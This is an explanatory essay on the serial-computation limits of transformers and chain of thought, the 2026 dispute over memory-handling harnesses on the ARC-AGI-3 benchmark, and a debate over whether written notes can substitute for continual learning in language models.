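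The argument that a language model with a notebook can run any computer program applies equally to very simple devices, so it doesn't show that the model has no architectural gaps worth worrying about. Schuurmans's system simulated a machine called U₁₅,₂, which has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 rules. The 2024 paper uses an equivalent system of 2,027 rules that looks at only two symbols at a time. With enough tape and the right program, either set of rules could play chess or translate Chinese, but nobody would say that a list of 30 rules can play chess, because the skill is in the program, which somebody has to write.

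Universality means that a fixed network with enough outside memory can in principle carry out any computable task, but it doesn't establish that the network would find the right program for itself. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, so his demonstration is evidence that Flan-U-PaLM could follow simple rules without error, a much more modest capability than "universal" suggests.

### What training finds

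Even when a theorem shows that some setting of a network's weights would solve a problem, training may not find that setting. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* by training small transformers from scratch on a version of the five-cups problem, using the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. The transformers that wrote down the running result after every shuffle were right every time, on sequences of up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing.

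They also trained transformers to answer without a chain, giving them the correct order after every shuffle as feedback. These networks could follow about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Adding layers raises the limit but doesn't remove it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth growing like log *n* is enough for all regular languages, and reports that the depth required in theory closely matched what successful training needed. A deep model may therefore handle every sequence of swaps users are likely to type, even though its fixed depth still limits it.

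In other experiments, trained networks fell well short of what is theoretically possible. He and colleagues tested a problem with a known fixed-depth solution, but at length 128 their networks without a chain got only a quarter of the answers right. In another experiment, the networks wrote down only every *k*-th result of the cups problem, and they did no better than chance with any of these shortened chains. The researchers attribute this to limited depth, but a failure of training seems more likely. Networks with the same number of layers had followed 30 shuffles in one pass, so combining two or three between written steps should have been possible.

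Large models can also fail where small ones succeed. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models an equivalent problem in words, about rotating an object. With a full chain of thought, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. Beyond eight, no model scored above 7.5 per cent. If mistakes were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy after eight rotations would have been about 38 per cent, so the actual decline was somewhat steeper. All these models could write a chain as long as the theorem requires, but they didn't carry out the steps reliably.

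The light switch is a simpler case. Researchers have constructed transformers that solve it in one pass, but transformers trained to do so consistently struggle on long inputs. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite Hahn and Rofin's explanation that one extra flick always changes the answer, and a transformer can represent such a sensitive function only with very finely balanced weights. Training seldom finds those weights. With a chain of thought, the weights need much less precise balancing.

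Training sometimes finds parallel methods. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that shallow transformers learned to replace a long series of updates with a single pass through a few layers. Other architectures may not need such shortcuts. Merrill and colleagues found that a recurrent network, which updates an internal state after every token, learned the five-cups type of problem with one layer. It still takes *n* steps in sequence, but it doesn't have to write any of them down. A transformer's chain of thought is therefore a workaround for something a recurrent network does directly.

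None of this shows how many steps ordinary reasoning needs. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, replacing the chain with filler reduced the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, but nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on those problems. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of Qwen3-32B's chain on problems from the AIME, another mathematics competition, the model's accuracy was close to the share of problems whose answer already appeared in the part they kept. This shows that the model relies on its chain for the answer, but not that every earlier step was necessary.

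### What is affordable

Each written token requires a whole forward pass. For a model the size of Flan-U-PaLM, this is about a trillion arithmetic operations, roughly two per parameter. An ordinary computer can apply one of the 30 rules of U₁₅,₂ in a handful of operations.

Tracking the five cups through 1,000 swaps takes around 5,000 tokens if the model writes five letters after each swap, while o3 averaged 56,000 per attempt at an ARC puzzle. Other problems need far more. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer can decide whether a route exists through one-way streets if it writes a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length. For a map that takes up 10,000 tokens, that is about 100 million steps. They also say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice, so their result that chains of polynomial length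 cover all of P describes an ability that no one could use on large inputs.

### Which steps are unavoidable

A shorter chain would make these workarounds cheaper, so it matters how short a chain can be. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have proved few lower limits. Amiri and colleagues provide several for *unique hard attention*, a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks only at the position with the highest score. Such a transformer needs a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input for three tasks:

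- the light-switch problem
- finding the middle digit of a product
- finding the median of a list

The number of written steps needed to decide whether a route exists between two points in a graph without loops grows at least as fast as the number of connections times the logarithm of the number of points.

This is not obvious, because the heads can change which positions they attend to depending on the whole input. For example, one head can check whether every bit in a string is 1 by searching for a 0, without a chain. The proof for the light switch shows that fixing some of the bits can "distract" every head, so that a short chain depends on only part of the input. If even one bit is unread, the answer could be on or off.

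These limits show that a workaround needs many consecutive steps for one kind of network, not for every method. All three tasks in the list are in TC⁰, so circuits of fixed depth can solve them. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of a transformer could learn to use much shorter chains. Their experiments suggest that somewhat shorter chains are already possible, since small transformers still solved the light-switch problem when they wrote down only about every third result. An ordinary program also has to read every bit, so it takes just as many steps, but each one takes very little computation. If someone objects to a model using a long chain of thought to count light-switch flicks, giving it a calculator answers the objection.

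If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, any method that tracks the five cups with a reasonable number of gates must take more consecutive steps as the number of swaps, *n*, grows. But combining the swaps in pairs takes only about log *n* rounds, far fewer than the usual chain of *n* lines. For some other problems, nobody knows a comparable saving. One that Li and colleagues tested is *iterated squaring*, which is repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Researchers conjecture that it is inherently serial.

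The most general limit comes from *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), which proved that letting a chain grow slightly faster always makes new problems solvable, provided it already has at least *n* steps. For example, some problems can be solved in *n*^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n* steps. The theorem uses the same idealised transformer as Merrill and Sabharwal's, with a few additional assumptions, but doesn't depend on any unproven separation between classes. It builds on a classic result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating between transformers and computers is too imprecise to give such a fine distinction directly, so Le and colleagues pad the inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same amount of work smaller relative to the input's length.

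The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a familiar one. It also implies that no choice of weights can always avoid the extra steps. An ordinary sequential program can't always avoid them either, because a transformer can simulate each step of the program with one written step. If a program could solve one of these problems in fewer steps, the transformer could too. A Python interpreter would also need the extra steps, though each would take a tiny fraction of the computation that a transformer's step takes.

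## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over how a model's memory is handled

Written steps help a model only if it can still read them later. In 2026 OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how much of its earlier reasoning a model should be able to read during a test. On the same games and with the same reasoning setting, one model scored 62.7 per cent under one memory arrangement and 98.6 per cent under the other.

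### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026. It replaces the older coloured puzzles with 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan runs in which ghosts hold switches open. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

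According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on first sight. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games rests on this threshold, so the average person does not necessarily finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished a level, and *a* is the number the system used, then

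level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent.

A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and fails the rest scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21, or 29 per cent.

ARC Prize chose this measure partly to penalise brute force. However, only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and running code don't count, so a system can try a thousand moves in its own simulation of the game without penalty.

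ARC Prize divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them before building a system. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on these games by replaying human moves. Test conditions often differ too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates competition entries, which run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, from commercial models that play the public games without those limits.

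At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. The official harness gave models no tools. Its short prompt told them to win the game and said their entire reply would be carried over to the next turn.

### What the official harness discarded

ARC Prize first explained the low scores as faults in the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the semi-private games. The models often identified what a key did without working out the general rule, or mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one such as Tetris. They could also pass a level without learning how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of that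 theory on the second level and never recovered.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, had scored only 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game from scratch each time.

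The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A board takes at least 4,096 characters to write out, so the record could hold at most 42 boards. Even some of the shorter games take well over 100 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it thought for less time before each action. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had passed the first. These are OpenAI's results for its own product, and the headline figures combine the two settings, so they don't show how much each contributed.

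The result only partly overturns ARC Prize's diagnosis. Forgetting could well explain why a model passes a level and learns nothing from it. But it doesn't explain Opus 4.7's theory about clicking well, because that theory caused problems when the model carried it forward. GPT-5.6 Sol also still scored below the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on the public games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize first responded that official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then took a different position, ruling out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings available to every customer. He said that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but that this was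 acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

The headline's claim doesn't follow from the figures, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent on the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning between actions and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

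| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

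The Provider Adapter scored higher at every level and cut the cost by 34 to 60 per cent. Some of that saving could arise because a stuck model keeps using tokens. But ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved under both harnesses, including public games. On those, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and ran 3.66 times faster.

So better results don't always require more computation, although they did when o3 attempted ARC-AGI-1. A scaffold that keeps the model from repeating its work can raise the score while lowering the cost. At maximum effort, Astra with the Provider Adapter still cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

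The bottom row of the table shows a surprising result: under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model may do that thinking privately and then lose it. Comparing the length and content of the notes at the two settings would help test this.

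The other surprise is that the Provider Adapter still scored 96.7 per cent without reasoning. If the setting really turns private reasoning off, there was little of it to preserve, so much of the improvement in that row may come from how the harness keeps and summarises the game's history rather than from the reasoning that OpenAI's post emphasised.

ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI systems, because even a system that could finish a game might need to explore far more than a person. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people, although brute-force systems still need many more actions.

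This is good evidence that Astra did not find its solutions by trying moves at random. In Chollet's terms, it needed little experience of each game. But counting actions leaves out the experience a model gained in training, which may have included similar games.

The same doubt applies to other recent models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having practised on similar games, but they don't show what Anthropic trained it on.

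### Should a model have to keep its own notes?

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

The argument for the Provider Adapter starts from the human testers, who kept their memories throughout a game. If a tester forgot all her thoughts after every move and had only a record of recent moves and the remarks she had made aloud, she would probably play badly, but nobody would conclude that she couldn't work out the rules of a game. Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between performance and competence fits this case well because the missing memory interferes with an ability that the model may still have.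 Retained reasoning and compaction also give the model no information about the games that it hasn't already seen or worked out.

Defenders of the Standard harness can reply that the tester would do better if she knew she would forget, because she would say her plan aloud so that she could read it afterwards. The official prompt told models that their replies would carry over, so they could do the same. Astra did this quite well, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it still planned to make. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

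Models have improved quickly at ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The gain from 7.8 to 62.7 is still large, though it may reflect better play as well as better notes.

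Neither harness reproduces the conditions of the human test. People had no scratch pad, but they also didn't need to decide after each move which thoughts to save. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness makes them work in a way they have practiced less. Someone who cares about generality could say that the test should partly measure how well a model adapts to this kind of new arrangement.

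The Provider Adapter score is the better evidence that Astra can work out and win unfamiliar games, because the harness doesn't supply the rules or choose the moves. The Standard score is more relevant to whether Astra can manage its own memory during a long task, because the Provider Adapter does that part for it. Outsiders also can't see the preserved reasoning, so they can't check what the model carries from one action to the next.

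Later results depend heavily on the choice. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports Standard scores of 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same models at 97.7, 100 and 97.5 per cent. GPT-6.2 moves ahead of Fable 5.2, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 31 points to less than three. The Standard harness still separates the leading models, though part of the difference may reflect their skill at taking notes.

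### Harnesses that add tools or advice

The Provider Adapter preserves what the model has already seen and thought. Other harnesses also let it run programs, or include advice from people who know the benchmark. Fox and colleagues, at Duke University, designed PRO-LONG to add as little advice as possible. It records every board, action and result in a log, which the model can search with its own code. They compared it with the same coding agent without the log, and with three more elaborate harnesses. The table leaves out one of these, Schema, because its published results keep only the better of up to two attempts at each game. All the scores are for the public games, with at most 500 actions per game:

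| Model | Harness | What it provides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Coding agent only | Code tools and the agent's own notes | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | PRO-LONG | Code tools, a complete log and a prompt of about 30 lines | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | WorldModeler | Code tools, two helper agents, vision and a prompt of about 600 lines | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | PRO-LONG | As above | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arcgentica | A main agent that directs four specialised ones | 39.0% |

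WorldModeler's extra four points over PRO-LONG could be chance, since it played each game only once, and it used 5.8 times as many tokens.

The improvement also depended on the tools the model could use with the log. When Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the log but allowed it only to read files, it scored 23.1 per cent. A text-search tool raised this to 27.2 per cent and Python to 38.3. Erasing the model's own notes after every call made almost no difference, because the log already contained the information the model needed.

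One game shows what Python contributed. The player moves two blocks at once through a maze. The agent wrote a simulation of the rules and a program to search it for routes of more than 50 moves. It got a perfect score in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2 per cent. The model discovered the rules and wrote the program, but the computer did the searching, just as it does the counting when a model uses Python to count letters.

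ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica, raises the question of advice more directly. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims an unverified score of 36.08 per cent at a cost of $1,005, which Fox and colleagues later recalculated as 39.0 per cent under newer scoring rules. Symbolica compares this with 0.25 per cent, at a cost of $8,900, for Opus 4.6 without the harness. The comparison seems to set public games against harder semi-private ones, because The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.25 per cent as Opus 4.6's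 launch score, and ARC Prize's official scores never come from the public games.

Chollet complained in the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that Symbolica's prompts were entirely specific to the benchmark. A former contributor to the underlying software replied that the software is general and only what a user connects to it is specific. Both points can be true, but Chollet's matters more for interpreting the score, because the prompts were part of the system that produced it.

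Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, makes a larger claim in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports that score for Opus 5 with a PRO-LONG-style log and contrasts it with the model's official 30.16 per cent. This again compares public games with semi-private ones, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the harness helps, though it may help a great deal.

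### Does a harness work on games its designers haven't seen?

ARC Prize excludes specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial in which researchers built harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the full public set. With an early harness from the Duke group, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 with or without the harness. The paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to others.

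Those two examples don't support that conclusion very well. The Decoder called TR87, the successful case, a known game, but it is not one of the three that the paper names. If the list is complete, the harness worked almost perfectly on one unseen game and failed completely on another. Symbolica reports that its own agent, using the same model, scored 69 per cent on TR87 and 0.2 per cent on BP35. The difference may have more to do with how hard BP35 was for Opus 4.6 than with which games the designers had seen.

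Later results fit this explanation. Fox and colleagues ran Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 with PRO-LONG on the 25 public games, allowing 2,000 actions and keeping the better of up to two attempts, and it averaged 97.4 per cent. With a zero on BP35, the highest possible average would have been 96 per cent, so Fable 5 must have scored above zero on that game. But both the model and the harness had changed by then, and anyone could study the public games.

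The competition gives better evidence because its games are hidden. ARC Prize awarded the first interim prize to Tufa Labs for The Duck, a harness in which a fairly small open model plays by writing and running Python. The Duck continually discards its oldest messages, much as the official harness did, so losing old history does not always prevent a model from playing well. The team found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the competition with a score of 72.56 per cent. A system built for ARC-AGI-3 can evidently handle ARC-AGI-3 games that its designers have never seen, but it is unclear whether it would be useful elsewhere.

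PRO-LONG has passed one test of that kind. Fox and colleagues also tried it on NetHack, an old dungeon game whose rules a model probably knows from its training. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, either with a log that carried over between games or with no log. Its best game averaged 24.5 per cent progress with the log and 13.5 per cent without. The advantage was small in the first game, when there were no earlier games to search. The log therefore helps with more than ARC-AGI-3, although both tests are games whose boards a program can read as text.

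## Whether notes can replace learning

GPT-5.6 benefited from its earlier games through the NetHack log, although playing them had not changed the model. A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so one that works on a company's software all day retains nothing from that work the next morning unless the scaffold has saved something for it to read.

Researchers use the term *continual learning* for acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training ends. Current systems mostly rely on notes instead, and people disagree about whether better notes could replace learning.

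### A diary for a model with amnesia

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new memories. Many rely on diaries, which they reread to find out what has been happening. A model's weights hold a lot of knowledge from training, and a context window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a 300-page book. But nothing moves from the window into the weights, so when a conversation ends, the model loses whatever it worked out during it.

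Scaffolds supply notes in several forms. Claude and ChatGPT can summarise past conversations into a profile that the scaffold adds to each new conversation. Coding agents start every session by reading a file about the project. Other scaffolds search a large store of documents and copy relevant passages into the prompt. Compaction, part of the harness that helped Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games, does a similar job within one long task.

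Many people with this kind of amnesia still get better at a physical skill when they practise it, even if they don't remember practising. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve this way, so the comparison makes models look better than they are in this respect.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* uses the example of Leonard, the hero of *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself and can only check them later. It also describes the usual alternative to notes, which is to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. That is like having to relearn driving from the first lesson to learn parallel parking.

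### Can a model imitate learning?

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argued that notes and long context windows keep a system from losing information but don't replace real continual learning, which he thinks builds new knowledge, including new ways of thinking about a subject. One of his examples is AlphaZero, which started with random weights and reached expert level at board games by playing against itself. After each stretch of play, a fixed rule adjusted the weights, and later learning built on what came before. He thinks no system of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and no text given to GPT-2 could make it as capable as GPT-5.

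Language models learn largely by imitation, since they are trained mainly to predict text that people wrote. Byrnes uses a thought experiment about the Atari game Breakout to question whether a model that imitates people well enough would also imitate the way they improve with experience. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of a learning program, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. We then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than any play in its training data.

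His reason is that the program got better by changing its weights millions of times. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its *activations*, the temporary numbers a network computes as it reads. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning rule and run it, but a transformer can only find the closest match that transformers can compute. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out, and a system that does so is learning for itself, not imitating.

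He accepts that a model can mimic a few steps of learning within its context window, and thinks future models might match what people learn in a minute. He also cautions that his argument does not prove that language models are unintelligent or cannot lead to superintelligence.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that the limit comes from the architecture, not from imitation. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many serial steps it can carry out in one pass, including steps of learning, however its developers trained it.

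Another commenter offered a counterexample, an agent that learned by imitating a second agent's recorded progress and could then handle unfamiliar control tasks. Byrnes asked whether it had ever outperformed everything in the recording. If not, it might have copied the second agent's discoveries without learning how to make its own. The commenter had thought one of the graphs showed the agent outperforming the recording, but conceded having misread it.

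One small result supports the other side. A recurrent network trained to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines, using runs of 50 steps, kept learning correctly up to step 100. The rule tracks only a count and an average for each machine, so the network had little to reproduce. Imitation can evidently pass on some learning procedures, but this one is much simpler than a procedure that creates new concepts.

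### Linear algebra from a textbook

Linear algebra is the study of grids of numbers, called matrices, and what they do to lists of numbers. Byrnes imagines a language model trained on data from before the subject existed, or on modern data with the subject and everything that depends on it removed. Someone then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the subject further.

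He strongly predicts that it could not. Each concept in the subject makes sense only in terms of others, so a typical textbook sentence connects one unfamiliar thing to another. The model has a single forward pass to understand enough to write a useful first word. On the next pass its weights are the same, so the textbook is just as obscure, and so are the model's own notes. Writing more notes only adds more obscure text. He thinks even the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent the subject, would make no difference.

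A student with the same books and a notepad might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read. Sentences that meant nothing to her in the first week would start to make sense, and so would her notes. If she could send those notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the material. In his view, she could manage without the notepad but not without the change in her brain.

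Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. He finds his prediction consistent with three observations:

- AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data.
- Mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.
- Models struggle most with unusual private software that has many interlocking parts.

All three have other possible explanations. Companies would buy good data even if models learned well from context, and private software may be too large for the context window.

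The experiment would also be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would take out much of modern physics, statistics and computer science, so the model might fail because it was worse at mathematics generally. To attribute a failure to the fixed weights, researchers would have to show that the same model succeeded after training on the textbooks.

### Three replies

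The main reply came from a commenter called Alex, who agreed that current models would fail the test but claimed that future models might pass it without changing their weights.

One reason to think notes can replace learning is that writing carries results from a model's last layers back to its first. A model that had understood something about matrices could therefore write a clear explanation and start from there.

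Alex also pointed to the activations that a model saves as it reads. For every token, the *KV cache* stores some of what each layer computed, and later passes use it. It may make little difference to a later pass whether help comes from changed weights or stored activations. After a good explanation of matrices, the activations stored for the final full stop could contain a rich representation of the idea.

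Byrnes objected that stored activations don't remove the limit on depth. Layer 4 cannot use what layer 7 stored for an earlier token, so the early layers always have little to work with. If understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices, a model may run out of layers before it reaches the idea it needs. Alex accepted the point about layers but argued that the model could get past the limit by writing tokens. Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain good explanations already. Adding the model's notes makes the textbook longer, and he doubts that *any* text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no previous exposure to linear algebra.

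Such a text might use the rule that turns a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is the original pair multiplied by three. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1), which is not a multiple of the original. A mathematician would call the rule a matrix and (1, 1) one of its eigenvectors, but we can explain the idea using only arithmetic. That favours Alex, since a good explanation can translate an unfamiliar concept into familiar ones.

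But the test requires progress beyond the textbooks, where translation becomes unwieldy. If every concept depends on two earlier ones, translating a concept ten levels up produces 2¹⁰, or 1,024, basic terms. Someone who has learned the subject treats each concept as a unit and doesn't have to translate it. A central question in the dispute is whether a model could come to treat a new concept as a unit just by reading about it.

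Alex's remaining reply was that training could improve the explanations. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for notes that help its later passes. The model might learn to invent analogies that suit it, explain an idea several ways, and notice when one explanation has failed and look for another. The process might be messy and very inefficient, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

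Another commenter saw a drawback in relying on written tokens, because each one replaces an elaborate internal state with a single choice from a fixed vocabulary. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a state made of 8,000 16-bit numbers occupies 128,000 bits. Alex agreed that this was a bottleneck but thought models might manage with it. Much of the internal state may indeed be irrelevant to the next step.

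A commenter who sided with Byrnes asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's results for the previous token directly. The fixed weights might then need to contain only a method of learning, while the activations held the new concepts. This would remove the limit on depth without forcing everything through words, but it would be a different architecture.

In the last reply of the exchange, Alex was slightly less confident than before, but still thought it plausible that a good enough explanation could exist for some near-future model. Alex added that automating AI research might not require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because the fields it draws on already have well-developed concepts.

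Both sides accept that one pass has limited depth and that writing adds further steps. They disagree about whether a text can summarise a half-understood subject well enough for the next pass to build on it. In the five-cups problem, the model needs only the current order of the cups to apply the next swap. Nobody has shown whether a comparably short summary would be enough for an unfamiliar science.

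### The nearest experiments

Ordinary success at long tasks would not convince Byrnes that notes can replace learning. When a commenter suggested that eight hours of programming in an unfamiliar codebase must involve some learning, he replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do it by recombining what she already knew. If he is right, a test needs material that cannot have been in the model's training data.

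*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) meets that requirement with invented languages. The researchers generated simple grammars at random and asked language models to predict the next symbol. All the models did worse than *n-gram* models, which predict a symbol from the few before it, and using a chain of thought did not change this. Since a transformer can in theory follow any such grammar if it writes enough steps, the models probably had trouble discovering the rules rather than following them. This supports the suspicion that models learn poorly from wholly unfamiliar text. However, the models had no textbook to explain the rules, the grammars did not involve interrelated concepts, and the experiment dates from January 2025.

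An experiment with real languages gave more mixed results. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text in the context window. A standard model lost much of its ability in the first language after it was given the second. Researchers then tested a design called Hope, in which parts of the network keep changing during use, some quickly and others slowly. With three levels of update speed, the model performed nearly as well as it had when learning one language alone.

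So the standard model learned something from context, but changing weights helped it keep what it had learned. Translation is still an easier test than linear algebra, because a new word for "river" refers to a concept the model already has.

There is also evidence that background knowledge matters. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that a model learned more from a set of documents when it was also trained on textbooks covering the basics those documents took for granted. The textbooks helped most with questions that required inference. Training on related but less essential material did more for recall of facts, perhaps partly because those texts mentioned the answers more often. The result fits the claim that isolated explanations are of little use without the concepts they depend on. But it concerns learning through training, so it doesn't show that a model couldn't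 get the basics from its context window.

### Fifty days of notes

A system can do a great deal of paid work without inventing a new science. People who think notes will suffice in practice propose short reminders that stay in the context window, such as which language a company prefers, along with longer documentation that the model opens when it needs it. Suppose a window holds a million tokens and half of it stays free for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of reminders after each, the other half will last

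500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

If the reminders grew by only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which could inherit the notes and condense them.

On this view, notes supply information, while intelligence improves with each new release. Current models are not very good at writing notes, because they have to guess what a later copy with the same weights but none of the day's experience will need to know. Developers could train this skill directly. One copy would write notes after a task, another would use them on later tasks, and the reward would depend on how well both copies did. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

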